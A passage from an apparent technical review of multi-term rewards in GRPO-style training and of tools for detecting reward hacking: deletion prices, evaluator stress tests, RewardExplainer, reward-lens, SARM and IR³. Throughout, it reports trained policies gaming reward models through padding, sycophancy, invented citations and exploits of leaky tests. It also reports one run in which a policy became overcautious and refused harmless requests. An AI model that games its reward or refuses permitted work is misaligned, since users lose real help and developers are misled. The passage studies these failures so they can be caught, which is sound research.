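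The policy learns from variance in the reward. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) shows that the gradient from a prompt scales with the standard deviation of its rewards before GRPO divides by that standard deviation. Two reward terms that both have a weight of 1 in the configuration file can therefore influence training unequally if their variances differ.

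Adjusting the weights is awkward because a term's influence depends on its weight squared times its variance. Halving format's weight would still leave it with 76% of the influence. If format kept its original weight, correctness would need a weight of about 3.6 to match its influence, and that weight would fall to about 1.7 once the policy solved 10% of problems.

A term's variance also matters more than its weight in real runs. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) proved that with large groups and independent terms, a term's correlation with the advantage equals its standard deviation divided by that of the total reward. In the example above, the correlation is 0.96 for format and 0.27 for correctness. They then trained models to translate English into Japanese with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The readability reward varied more in the run they plotted.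 Starting from Llama-3.2-3B, GRPO raised the readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 and lowered the accuracy score from 0.65 to 0.60. A separate judge preferred the trained model's translations to the original model's only 35.6% of the time. For two other starting models, the figures were 53.0% and 66.0%, so a dominant term doesn't always make the model worse overall.

A term's weight sometimes has no effect. In the 2% example, 85% of groups of eight responses contain no correct answer. Only the format reward varies within those groups, so dividing by the standard deviation cancels its weight.

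In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) trained agents in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. Agents earned 10 points for completing a task and a small extra reward for predicting the next observation, which could change an episode's total by at most 0.1. They failed often, so many groups contained only failures, and in those groups the prediction reward dominated the advantage. The agents moved to situations they could predict perfectly and stopped completing tasks. Cutting the prediction reward's coefficient from 0.1 to 0.01 barely changed the size of the advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the coefficient in groups where every attempt fails. The success rate still ended at 1% or less, compared with 49.5% for agents trained without the prediction reward. It recovered to 51.6% when Wang stopped dividing by the standard deviation. Many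 of the comparisons rest on a single run, but the cancellation follows from simple algebra and the collapse recurred at three model sizes.

The prediction term's share would have been the obvious quantity to track in those runs, but Wang had logged only batch averages and could not reconstruct it.

### What GRPO loses by adding first

Take two responses to one prompt and two pass-or-fail terms. If the totals are 0 and 1, GRPO gives advantages of −1 and +1. If they are 0 and 2, it gives the same advantages, although the better response now passes on both terms. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, use this example to argue that GRPO discards information when a reward has several terms. (They use the sample standard deviation, which makes the advantages ±0.71.)

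In this case the division causes the loss of information, since totals of 0 and 1 differ from totals of 0 and 2 until GRPO rescales them. The addition causes a separate loss, which is visible in a larger group. The eight responses below are scored with the equal-weight reward for correctness and format.

| Responses | Total | Advantage, terms added first | Advantage, terms normalized first |
|---|---|---|---|
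| 1 correct, plain | 1 | +0.77 | +1.65 |
| 4 wrong, formatted | 1 | +0.77 | +0.62 |
| 3 wrong, plain | 0 | −1.29 | −1.38 |

GRPO reinforces the only correct answer exactly as strongly as each of the four wrong answers with good formatting. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves that once the terms have been added, every combination with the same total gets the same advantage. In the last column, each term is normalized before the addition, and the correct answer moves well ahead because correct answers are rare in this group.

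Whether the tie was a mistake is debatable. Under equal weights, a correct plain answer and a wrong formatted one are supposed to count the same. Normalizing each term before adding them changes this by giving extra weight to whichever term varies less. But few developers choose weights with such trade-offs in mind, so the change is often an improvement.

### GDPO and its results

GDPO (group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization), which Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA published in January 2026, has three steps. It standardizes each term within the prompt's group, adds the standardized terms with their weights, and then standardizes the sums across the whole batch:

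$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i} - \text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{std}(r_k)}, \qquad \hat A_i = \frac{A_i - \text{mean}_{\text{batch}}(A)}{\text{std}_{\text{batch}}(A)}$$

Ichihara and colleagues had proposed the same per-term step four months earlier, without the batch-wide step. In their translation experiment, the per-term step raised the Llama model's win rate from 35.6% to 68.8%.

GDPO does not always distinguish responses that have the same total reward. Liu and colleagues give an example with three responses that each total 1, two by passing the first term and one by passing the second, and write that GDPO would tell them apart. But the standardized terms in this example are exact opposites, so with equal weights they cancel and every advantage is still zero.

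GDPO also doesn't equalize the terms' influence when one term rarely varies. The proof that it equalizes influence assumes very large groups. In the 2% example with groups of eight, correctness varies in only 15% of groups and would supply about 13% of the variance, up from 7%. It is therefore still necessary to log each term's share of the variance, using the standardized terms instead of the raw ones.

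Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on tool calling, mathematics and programming. The table shows some of their results. "Too long" means over 4,000 tokens, since the length term rewarded responses that stayed within that limit.

| Task and starting model | Measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Accuracy | 17.9% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| | Correct format | 4.7% | 76.3% | 80.7% |
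| AIME math, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Accuracy | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| | Too long | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| AIME math, DeepSeek-R1-7B | Accuracy | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| | Too long | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Apps programming, DeepSeek-R1-7B | Tests passed | 28.1% | 68.1% | 67.8% |
| | Programs with bugs | 32.9% | 20.3% | 18.8% |

GDPO did better than GRPO in most comparisons, though GRPO was slightly ahead in a few. On AIME, a hard mathematics competition, both methods traded some accuracy for shorter answers.

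The training curves for the 1.5B math model show this. Under both methods, the policy maximized the length reward within about 100 steps, while correctness dipped. Correctness then kept rising under GDPO, but under GRPO it recovered and started falling again after roughly 400 of the 500 steps. At about the same time, the longest response in each GRPO batch began to grow sharply, even though the average length reward stayed almost perfect. It is therefore worth logging the worst cases as well as the mean of any term that is close to its maximum.

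The comparison doesn't establish that lost information caused the late decline, because GDPO also normalizes across the batch, and some GDPO runs failed to converge without that step. Removing GRPO's division did not help in the tool-calling task, where the policy never learned the format and scored 0% on it. Wang's result was the opposite, so removing the division does not reliably fix the problem.

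Later tests by other groups are less favorable to GDPO. In *CorrGRPO*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) trained four sizes of a coding model. GDPO's average pass rate was within 0.2 points of GRPO's at three sizes and 1.6 points higher at the largest. With GDPO-style normalization, Wang's agents avoided total collapse but reached only 31.2% success, compared with 49.5% for agents that never had the prediction reward. In the logs in *What Broke & Why* (2026), four variants failed to beat a simpler baseline, but this is weak evidence because one was unstable and another ran out of memory. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), however, reports a clear success in image generation. Training on faithfulness to the prompt or on visual appeal alone lowered the other score, while GDPO raised faithfulness by 10.5% and visual appeal by 3.5%.

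Noise may explain some of the failures. When a learned score barely differs between responses, most of the difference can be error, and dividing by the standard deviation enlarges that error to the scale of a real difference. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division improved results in that situation, and *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the minimum noise in the update grows as the variance of the rewards shrinks. Both results concern a single reward, but GDPO applies the same division to every term.

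Terms near their maximum cause a similar problem. If seven of eight responses already have the right format, the eighth gets −2.65 from that term alone. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) multiplies each weight by $(1-s)^\gamma$, where $s$ is the term's average as a fraction of its possible range and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the discount. At $\gamma = 1$, a term at 98% of its range keeps 2% of its weight. This improved correctness over GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons on math benchmarks, with one training run per setting. A term that can never reach its nominal maximum keeps too much weight under this rule.

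The most dependable fix so far is to reward the easy term only when the model succeeds on the hard one. Liu and colleagues first tried lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 and 0.5, which changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. They then gave the length reward only to correct answers. With GDPO, the 7B model's AIME accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above where it had started, and 12.3% of its answers were too long. With GRPO and the same rule, accuracy was 53.3% and 29.2% of answers were too long. *What Broke & Why* gives the same advice, based on its failed runs.

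### Reward models with named dimensions

A single score from a reward model can't be separated into terms, so some developers have trained reward models to return several scores. *Sailing by the Stars*, a survey of reward models by Wu (2025), describes an early example. Fine-Grained RLHF (2023) collected separate feedback on the relevance, factual accuracy and completeness of individual segments of a response.

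ArmoRM (2024) scored each response on 19 dimensions, including helpfulness, truthfulness, safety and code readability. A small gating network computed the weight of each dimension from the prompt, so the weights were the same for every response in a group. The share formula above still applies, as long as the log includes the weights for each prompt. Most of the scores also rose with the length of the response, so ArmoRM's developers subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each one.

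In much of the work from 2025 and 2026, rubrics have taken over this role. A rubric's criteria are named dimensions written for a particular prompt, so they are more specific than "helpfulness" but harder to plot, because they change from prompt to prompt. Sorting the criteria into a few types, such as factual accuracy, coverage and style, makes it possible to plot each type throughout training. Methods for adjusting term weights have also begun to use rubrics. Focal Reward, a 2026 method that Wang, Chen and colleagues list among related work, estimates how close each rubric criterion is to saturation.

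Before language models were trained this way, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis et al., 2019) used the same decomposition to explain an agent's choices. The agent learns a separate estimate of future reward for each term. Subtracting the estimates for two actions, term by term, shows why the agent prefers one of them. A simulated lunar lander might fire its engine because the lower risk of crashing outweighs the penalty for using fuel. When there are many terms, the method looks for the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. The same subtraction works for two responses in a GRPO group and is often the fastest way to understand a surprising update.

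### Exploits that a term log misses

An exploit can be confined to one term. If an answer checker accepts a response that lists every plausible answer, the policy can learn to write such lists. The correctness term will then rise while the others stay flat, which looks like real improvement. The leaky programming tests described earlier had the same problem, since all the false reward came through the term meant to measure success. A breakdown by term therefore can't replace a gold reward. It is most useful when at least one term is trustworthy and the gain comes from a different one.

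Terms also interact. Hu and colleagues' coding reward has seven, including separate terms for valid syntax, successful compilation, running without errors and passing every test. Each of these depends on the one before, so fixing a single typo can raise all four at once. Another term rewards structural similarity to a reference solution. A program that runs and closely copies the reference's structure can score 0.70 while failing the tests, compared with 1.0 for a correct program that looks nothing like the reference and runs no faster.

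Giving the length reward only when the answer is correct creates a different problem for the log. Suppose every response is equally short and only some are correct. The correctness and length terms then rise and fall together, and with equal weights the formula assigns half of the advantage to length, although the responses don't differ in length. In such a case it is better to log the raw length score next to the conditional reward.

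Finally, a term may not measure what its name suggests. The readability score in the translation experiment penalized difficult Japanese words, and the Llama policy eventually stopped using Japanese altogether. One of its outputs was an English sentence, which scored 0.99 for Japanese readability. A log of the individual terms would have shown readability rising and accuracy falling, but someone would have had to read the output to find out why.

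## Testing which features a reward model pays for

A reward model with a single output doesn't split its score into parts that researchers can log. To find out how much of the score came from bold headings or a confident tone, researchers can edit the response and score it again, or trace the score through the reward model's internal layers. Editing is simpler, works even on closed models, and has given more trustworthy results so far.

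### The price of a feature

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, call the average drop in score from deleting a feature, such as headers, its price. The deletion keeps every other character. Over $N$ responses that contain the feature, the price is

$$\text{price} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(s_i - \tilde{s}_i\big)$$

where $s_i$ is the reward model's score for response $i$, on a standard scale, and $\tilde{s}_i$ is its score for the same response with the feature deleted. A price of 0.2 means that responses lose a fifth of a standard deviation along with the feature. A negative price means that the reward model scores them higher without it. The deletion removes all of a response's headers at once, so a price per header requires dividing by the average number removed.

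Simple text-matching rules are enough to detect many features. Wang, Du and colleagues wrote eight such rules for the rent-seeking experiments described earlier. They found that formatting had the most rent under one reward model, and lists of outside resources had the most under another.

A good deletion rule changes only the feature, so there is little doubt about what caused the drop in score. But some features can't be deleted without changing something else. Shortening a response also removes content, so this method can't measure the score drop due to length alone. This is the main reason that score drops predicted policies' later behavior less well than a covariance measure did in the same experiments. Sycophancy is just as hard to delete from an answer written mainly to agree with the user.

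Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested the deletion measurement on reward models they had deliberately altered. They retrained eight copies of one reward model on pairs of responses that differed in a single feature, and shifted the labels on those pairs to raise or lower the reward for that feature. They changed the rewards for both headers and list markers in each copy, making 16 changes to detect. Deletion detected all 16 on responses from before reinforcement learning, and 15 on responses from policies trained for 600 steps. A change counted as detected only if the measured change went in the right direction and was at least three times the typical change in features the researchers had left alone. That typical change was about 0.07 standard deviations, so a smaller difference between two reward models' rewards for a feature may mean nothing.

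The measured reward for a feature depends on the responses as well as on the reward model. The implanted changes in the reward for list markers measured between 0.73 and 0.99 on the early responses, but only between 0.20 and 0.49 on responses from the trained policies. Measurements from the start of a run can therefore be badly out of date by the end. Scoring the same edited responses with the gold scorer also helps. If the gold score drops as much as the proxy score, the feature was probably useful.

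### Why prices do not add up

On 18,537 responses from the trained policies, the original reward model's score fell by these amounts:

| Deleted from the response | Average drop in score |
|---|---|
| Headers and bold type | 0.174 |
| List markers | 0.028 |
| Both | 0.485 |

Deleting both cost 2.4 times as much as the two separate deletions added together. To see why, let $a$ be the value of headers in a response without list markers, $b$ the value of list markers in a response without headers, and $h$ the adjustment when a response has both. The three measurements then give

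$$a + h = 0.174, \qquad b + h = 0.028, \qquad a + b + h = 0.485$$

and the solution is $h = -0.283$, $a = 0.457$ and $b = 0.311$. Headers are worth 0.457 in a response without list markers but only 0.174 in one that has them. The two features are substitutes, presumably because either one is enough to make a response look organized.

A policy that stopped using headers could still gain about 0.311 in reward from list markers alone, although testing the features one at a time would suggest that list markers have almost no effect on the reward. If the policy stopped using headers because the developers had penalized them, the penalty would have shifted the exploit to list markers instead of ending it.

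If each feature needs a single number, a reasonable choice is its average effect over both orders of deletion, which economists call the Shapley value. This is about 0.32 for headers and 0.17 for list markers. Testing every combination of features soon becomes impractical, but testing the pairs that often appear together is usually enough.

### Stress tests during training

The Evaluator Stress Test, which Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026) introduced in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, applies a similar idea at each checkpoint. It asks whether a response's score depends more on its layout or on its text. For each sampled response, the procedure is as follows:

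1. Make five versions with a different layout, for example by turning paragraphs into bullet points or removing headers. Their length has to stay within 5% of the original.
2. Make five more versions that keep the layout and change the text, by paraphrasing it or extracting the key information.
3. Discard any version that changes the meaning. Automatic checks require high textual similarity to the original, and each version has to imply the other.
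4. Score all the remaining versions and compute the average drop from each kind of change.

With $\Delta_{\text{form}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{content}}$ for the two average drops and $\epsilon$ for a tiny constant, the test statistic is

$$G = \frac{\Delta_{\text{form}}}{\Delta_{\text{form}} + \Delta_{\text{content}} + \epsilon}$$

and the test flags a response when $G$ exceeds 0.6. One of the paper's examples is a clear summary that the judge scored 8.1 out of 10 and people scored 7.9. Its drops were 0.08 for layout and 0.15 for text, so $G$ is 0.35 and the test passes it. Another example is a repetitive response full of bullet points, which the judge scored 8.2 and people scored 5.1. Here the drops were 0.31 and −0.12.

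In the second example, $G$ is 1.63, although Akter and colleagues state that it lies between 0 and 1. Had the text drop been −0.40, $G$ would have been about −3.4, and the test would have passed an even more suspicious response. Treating negative drops as zero fixes this flaw in the formula.

Turning paragraphs into bullets adds formatting and removing headers takes it away, so if a judge scores formatted text higher, the two effects partly cancel in the average. It is safer to average additions and removals separately. Because the text changes have to preserve meaning, $\Delta_{\text{content}}$ mostly measures sensitivity to wording. Deleting a key fact would test more directly whether content affects the judge's score.

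Akter and colleagues evaluated the method on 1,200 response pairs that three people had labeled, from Llama 3 models trained on four tasks. They report a precision of 74.2% (the share of flagged responses that were exploiting the judge) and a recall of 78.6% (the share of exploiting responses that the method flagged). But the same table gives those figures for one combination, summarization with GPT-4 as judge, and lower figures for every other combination. Other tables in the paper give 71.7% and 75.2% overall, which agrees better with the results for individual combinations. At the study's exploitation rate of 17.1%, the method would flag about 180 of 1,000 responses, about 50 of them wrongly, and miss about 40 exploiting responses.

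The figures are for the stress test combined with two other detectors, which track how well the judge's scores correlate with human scores and check for correct answers with invalid reasoning. Without the stress test, precision falls to 68.1% and recall to 70.8%, so it helps, but the other two detectors account for most of the performance. The paper also reports 78.4% precision and 81.7% recall for agents in games and simulated robotics, but these numbers are not evidence for the stress test. They had already appeared in Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, which used six detectors and did not test layout against content.

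The ten versions take about 0.8 seconds per response, and the whole system adds only 2.1% to training time. Akter and colleagues also report that warnings came a median of three checkpoints before human raters noticed a decline in quality. That is a substantial part of a ten-checkpoint run, but the evidence for it comes mainly from the correlation tracker. In the summarization runs, that tracker raised the alarm at checkpoint 4 with one judge and checkpoint 3 with the other, as the correlation with human scores began a long decline (from 0.84 to 0.61 with GPT-4). This tracker needs new human labels throughout the run. The published protocol also reserves the first five checkpoints for calibration, during which no alarm could sound. A team that runs only the layout and text edits shouldn't count on three checkpoints' notice.

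On its own, the stress test misses most exploits that have nothing to do with layout. It found 76.4% of formatting exploits but only 14.2% of confident falsehoods, 11.7% of sycophantic answers and 18.3% of invented citations. This follows from the test's design, since every version of a false answer is still false and the judge keeps rewarding it. The test would probably have missed the fabrication in the rent-seeking experiments.

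### Finding features nobody listed

Deletion rules and stress tests both start from a list of suspected features. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to suggest new ones. The language model is given a prompt, two responses and which response the reward model scored higher, and it describes in plain language what might have led to the higher score.

Two tests then check each suggestion. An editing model adds the suggested feature to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its score, and removes it from the higher-scoring response, which should lower its score. The explainer first learns to imitate suggestions from GPT-4o, then trains on pairs in which the preferred suggestion passed both tests.

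He and colleagues tried this on three reward models with three explainers of 4 to 12 billion parameters. The ranges below cover all of them. "Fixed list" is an older method that chooses from predefined attributes.

| Source of suggestions | Adding raises the score | Removing lowers it | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | 25–30% | 26–28% | 19–23% |
| GPT-4o | 46–50% | 44–47% | 35–38% |
| RewardExplainer | 53–65% | 46–59% | 38–48% |

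Passing one test is weak evidence, because an edit that moved the score at random would pass half the time. Passing both is stronger evidence, since random edits would do so about a quarter of the time. Most of the trained explainer's suggestions failed at least one test, although they predicted which response the reward model preferred with 82% to 92% accuracy. An explanation can evidently predict the preferred response while naming a feature that didn't cause the preference, so a suggestion is worth acting on only after the edits have confirmed it.

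He et al. derived a list of six suspicious preferences from 50 pairs scored by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B. The model appeared to favor padding, polished vocabulary, repetition of the user's details, applications nobody had asked about, assertive wording, and precise statements of uncertainty, such as "80–90% confidence" attached to an estimate with no such basis. A person should review the list, because a feature on it can also improve an answer, as a well-founded error range does.

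The editing can introduce error, because a language model that adds a confident tone may also fix a typo or lengthen a sentence. RATE, a 2024 method cited by He and colleagues, corrects for this by editing twice, so that both texts it compares have been edited.

The list can also help repair a reward model. He and colleagues inserted the six features into the worse response of existing preference pairs, checked that it was still worse, and trained three reward models to keep preferring the better response. On a benchmark of resistance to reward hacking, two of the models improved from 70.2 to about 78 and the third from 76.9 to 78.0. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data brought them to 74.8, 76.2 and 77.6, so the targeted examples added between 0.4 and 3.1 points. The researchers did not train a policy against the repaired reward models, so the benefit for reinforcement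 learning is still unknown.

### Tracing a score through the layers

Most reward models are language models with a different last step. Instead of predicting a word, the reward head multiplies the final internal state $h$ by a weight vector $w$ and adds a constant, so the score is $r = w^\top h + b$. Each layer of the network adds its output to a running total, and $h$ is that total at the end. The score is therefore a sum as well:

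$$r = w^\top h_{\text{embed}} + \sum_{\ell} \left( w^\top \text{attn}_\ell + w^\top \text{mlp}_\ell \right) + b$$

Here $h_{\text{embed}}$ is the starting state, $\text{attn}_\ell$ is the output of layer $\ell$'s attention block, which moves information between words, and $\text{mlp}_\ell$ is the output of its feed-forward block, which processes each word separately. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) provides a software library that computes every term. The library requires the reward model's weights, so it can't be used on closed models.

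Nadaf applied it to two 32-layer reward models: Skywork-Reward, which returns a single score, and ArmoRM, the 19-dimension model described earlier. The sum attributes most of the score to the end of the network. In every category Nadaf lists, the last feed-forward block was among the ten largest contributors for at least 192 of 200 response pairs.

To test whether these contributions reflect causes, Nadaf used patching, which replaces one block's activity on the preferred response with its activity on the rejected response, runs the rest of the network as usual, and measures how much the score changes. The results did not match the contributions. On a helpfulness pair, Skywork-Reward's last feed-forward block had the largest contribution (5.60 points), but patching it had almost no effect, while patching the first feed-forward block changed the score by 30.31 points. Across all 64 blocks,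 the average rank correlation between contribution and patching effect was −0.256 for Skywork-Reward and −0.027 for ArmoRM, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The exact averages mean little because they come from only three pairs per reward model, but none of the six correlations was above 0.125.

This can happen because patching an early block changes the input to every later block, while the sum counts only what each block writes directly into the final state. Nadaf adds that other blocks can compensate when a late one changes. Under either explanation, the largest terms in the sum are a poor guide to where a bias originates.

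To test something closer to a feature than a block, the library compares the reward model's internal activity on responses with and without some quality, such as agreement with the user. The difference gives a direction, and adding different amounts of it to the internal state shows how the score changes. In Skywork-Reward, agreement had the steepest slope, about one point of reward per unit added.

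There are reasons to doubt that this result confirms a causal effect. For all six qualities that Nadaf tested, the slope was between 2.8 and 3.0 times the direction's alignment with the reward head, so the intervention revealed almost nothing that couldn't be calculated from the weights. The slopes were also nearly the same for confidence (0.77) and hedging (0.71), which ought to be opposites. And when Nadaf scored edited responses with Skywork-Reward, the less sycophantic and less confident versions scored much higher. Each of these comparisons used only two pairs, too few to settle the matter, but the conflict is a good reason to repeat the edits on a few hundred responses before trusting the internal measurement.

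### Building the features into the reward model

Another approach is to design the reward model so that its score is a sum of features from the start. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) do this in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, with a model called SARM. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a few active features from a large dictionary, in the hope that each feature has a recognizable meaning. SARM places one halfway up a Llama 3 model, discards the layers above it, and computes the reward as

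$$r(x,y) = \sum_i w_i z_i$$

with $z_i$ the activity of feature $i$ and $w_i$ its learned weight. In the largest version, the dictionary has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any response. Developers can log these products during a training run just as they would log the terms of a composite reward.

Zhang and colleagues give plausible examples. A feature for calculations and programming has a positive weight, and one for harmful advice has a negative weight. When they multiplied the weight of a safety feature by a constant, the scores of safe responses to dangerous requests rose and other scores hardly changed. Restricting SARM to a few features didn't make it a worse reward model. It scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a test of agreement with known preferences, slightly ahead of GPT-4.1 at 72.3.

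The meaning of the features is less certain. GPT-4o wrote the descriptions after reading texts that activate each feature. It labeled one feature as ethical considerations, but one of the three published texts for that feature is a stock closing line that invites further questions. The reward model may therefore be rewarding either good ethics or a polite ending.

Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) independently tested SARM on two preference datasets in *Beyond Routing Weights*. They asked a language model whether new examples fit a feature's description, and correlated its answers with the feature's activity. The correlations were 0.063 and 0.162, so the descriptions were very poor predictors of when a feature would be active. They also removed features one at a time and tested SARM on the examples where each feature was strongest. Removing the feature changed which response SARM scored higher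 in 0.66% and 1.40% of cases.

The poor descriptions are a bigger problem for monitoring than the removal result, because a chart of "ethical considerations" is misleading if the feature tracks something else. When up to 192 features contribute to a score, a single feature will rarely decide it, even if the decomposition is accurate. The paper also proposes a design that combines 20 scoring heads, with weights that depend on the prompt, and interprets each head through the response pairs on which it made the most difference. The descriptions of these heads did better, with correlations of 0.357 and 0.421, but on one dataset removing a head still changed only 1.29% of decisions.

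### Inferring the reward from the trained policy

All of these tests examine the scorer. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the policy's responses before and after training and infers a reward that would explain the change.

The method relies on a standard result about training with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$. If training reaches its optimum, the trained policy $\pi_E$ is related to the original policy $\pi_0$ by

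$$\pi_E(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

Rearranging shows that the reward is $\beta \log(\pi_E/\pi_0)$ plus a constant for each prompt, so the responses that training made much more likely must have earned high reward.

To learn this reward, Beigi and colleagues train a network to identify which of five responses to the same prompt came from the trained policy. The other four come from the original policy. The odds that a given response came from the trained policy are proportional to $\pi_E/\pi_0$, so a network that does this task well has learned the reward, up to its scale and a constant for each prompt. Researchers with the weights of both policies could also calculate the ratio directly from the policies' word probabilities, but training a separate network has the advantage that they can examine its parts.

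They do so with another sparse autoencoder, which splits the inferred reward into features. To find the features involved in hacking, they collect 100 to 500 known hacked responses and compute each feature's average contribution to the reward on them. They flag a feature as suspicious if that contribution is positive and more than two standard deviations above the feature's usual level.

Beigi and colleagues first trained Llama 2 policies against five known reward models so they could compare the inferred rewards with the real ones. The rank correlations were between 0.81 and 0.89. They then trained new policies on the inferred rewards, and GPT-4 preferred these to the original trained policies in 46% to 49% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no overall preference.

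In a run that had learned to pad its answers, the method found 22 suspicious features, including groups for verbose elaboration, restatement and needless caveats. In a run that had become overcautious, it found 19, mostly related to refusals and hedging. Given a hacked and a clean response, the suspicious part of the reward ranked the hacked one higher 86% to 91% of the time, compared with 68% to 72% for the original proxy reward. When Beigi and colleagues retrained the overcautious policy with a penalty on the suspicious features, its refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, and the policy still refused 91% of harmful ones.

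Inspecting the original reward model shows what a policy could gain from a feature, whereas *IR³* shows what the policy learned. Deletion tests would presumably show that all eight of the planted biases mentioned earlier affect the original model's reward, while the reward inferred by *IR³* should not depend on the two that policies ignored. *IR³* also works when the reward model is unavailable or when several rewards and penalties acted on the policy at once.

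It also has the opposite weakness, because anything that changed in training looks like something the policy was optimized for, even if the change was a side effect that no reward favored. Many different rewards could explain the same behavior, and real runs often stop well short of the theoretical optimum, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues found in theirs. The method also needs labeled examples, so someone has to know what the hacking looks like. Beigi and colleagues present it as an audit for finished runs. In principle it could compare any two checkpoints, but they leave its use during training as an open problem.

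### Which test to run, and when

| Stage | Test | Approximate cost | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building the reward model | SARM | Pretraining on about 1 billion tokens, then normal reward-model training | Control over the design |
| Before reinforcement learning | Deletion prices | One score per edited response | A rule for each feature |
| Before reinforcement learning | Suggested features, checked by adding and removing them | Two edits and two scores per suggestion | A language model to suggest and edit |
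| At each checkpoint | Deletion prices and the stress test | 0.8 seconds per response for the stress test | Current responses |
| After edits reveal a bias | Patching with reward-lens | 30 minutes per pair for a model with 8 billion parameters | The reward model's weights |
| After training | *IR³* | About 50,000 pairs of responses for the best results | Samples from both policies, known hacks |

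If the budget allows only one of these tests, it should be the one that measures how much the reward changes when features are deleted from the current policy's responses. For 500 responses and eight features, scoring the originals, the single deletions and all 28 pairs of deletions means running the reward model 18,500 times. Wang, Zhang and colleagues scored 512 responses at every training step, so this is about as much scoring as 36 of their steps, and it requires no new text generation.

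Suggested features come next because they can add to the list of deletions. Training a special explainer is optional, since it mostly just avoids some failed edits. GPT-4o needed 2.6 to 2.9 suggestions for each one that passed both tests, while RewardExplainer, the trained explainer, needed 2.1 to 2.6.

Patching 100 pairs would take about 50 hours on one GPU and would identify blocks, not features. Patching makes sense only for someone who already knows the bias and wants to change the reward model's internals.

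## Attributing changes in behaviour to the reward

A reward model can favor a feature that never spreads, as happened with the two planted biases that no policy exploited. A feature spreads when the responses that contain it score higher than the policy's other responses to the same prompt. After a small update, a feature's average changes by about the step size times its covariance with the reward. A team needs only sampled responses and their scores to estimate this covariance, so it can do so at any step of a run and for any feature it can measure.

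### Deriving the covariance rule

Take a single prompt. Let $\pi(y)$ be the probability of response $y$, and let $f(y)$ be the amount of some feature in it, such as 1 if the response has headers and 0 if it doesn't. The feature's average is $F = \mathbb{E}[f]$, with responses drawn from $\pi$. An update multiplies the probability of each response by some factor $\omega(y)$, so the new average is $\mathbb{E}[\omega f]$. The new probabilities have to sum to 1, which means that the average factor $\mathbb{E}[\omega]$ is 1. Therefore

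$$\Delta F = \mathbb{E}[\omega f] - \mathbb{E}[\omega]\,\mathbb{E}[f] = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, f)$$

This is true of any update, whatever caused it. The reward enters through an assumption about the factors. In the simplest model of reinforcement learning, a step of size $\eta$ multiplies each probability by $e^{\eta A}$, where $A$ is the response's advantage, and then rescales the results to sum to 1. Advantages average zero, so for a small step $\omega \approx 1 + \eta A$, and

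$$\Delta F \approx \eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(A, f) = \eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(r, f)$$

The last equality holds when the advantage is the reward $r$ minus its average, because subtracting a constant doesn't change a covariance. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the covariance has to be divided by it too.

With many prompts, the calculation should use the covariance within each prompt and then average over prompts, for the same reason that a reward term's variance has to be measured within prompts. Pooling the responses would make tables seem to raise the reward even if they had no effect and the policy just wrote them more often on easier prompts, where rewards are higher.

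Real training departs from the simple model because all responses share the network's parameters and the optimizer does more than follow the gradient. Studies of entropy, which measures how widely a policy spreads its probability over possible outputs, give some evidence of how much this matters. A similar argument predicts changes in entropy from a covariance. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) reports that the prediction had the right sign in 42 of 44 comparisons between neighboring checkpoints, with a median error of 12.7%. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found only weak correlations from one training step to the next, and suggests that the theory fails there because it assumes plain gradient descent. Both quantities also fluctuated a lot between steps in those runs. The rule is probably safer to apply over tens of steps than to a single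 step.

### A worked example

The reward is again 1 point for a correct answer plus half a point for formatting. The table gives the probability of each kind of response to one prompt at two stages of training.

| Response | Reward | Early | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, formatted | 1.5 | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| Correct, plain | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Wrong, formatted | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Wrong, plain | 0.0 | 0.40 | 0.03 |

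Early on, the policy is right 50% of the time and uses formatting 40% of the time. If the two were independent, 20% of responses would have both, but 30% do, so correctness and formatting have a covariance of 0.10. Their variances are 0.25 and 0.24. The covariances with the reward are then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\text{correct}, r) = 0.25 + 0.5 \times 0.10 = 0.30$$

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\text{formatted}, r) = 0.5 \times 0.24 + 0.10 = 0.22$$

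With a step size of 0.1, correctness should rise from 50% to 53.0% and formatting from 40% to 42.2%. An exact calculation gives the same figures to one decimal place.

The half-point bonus contributes 0.12 of formatting's 0.22, and the other 0.10 comes from formatted answers being correct more often. If the developers removed the bonus, formatting would still become more common at first, but at a little under half the previous rate.

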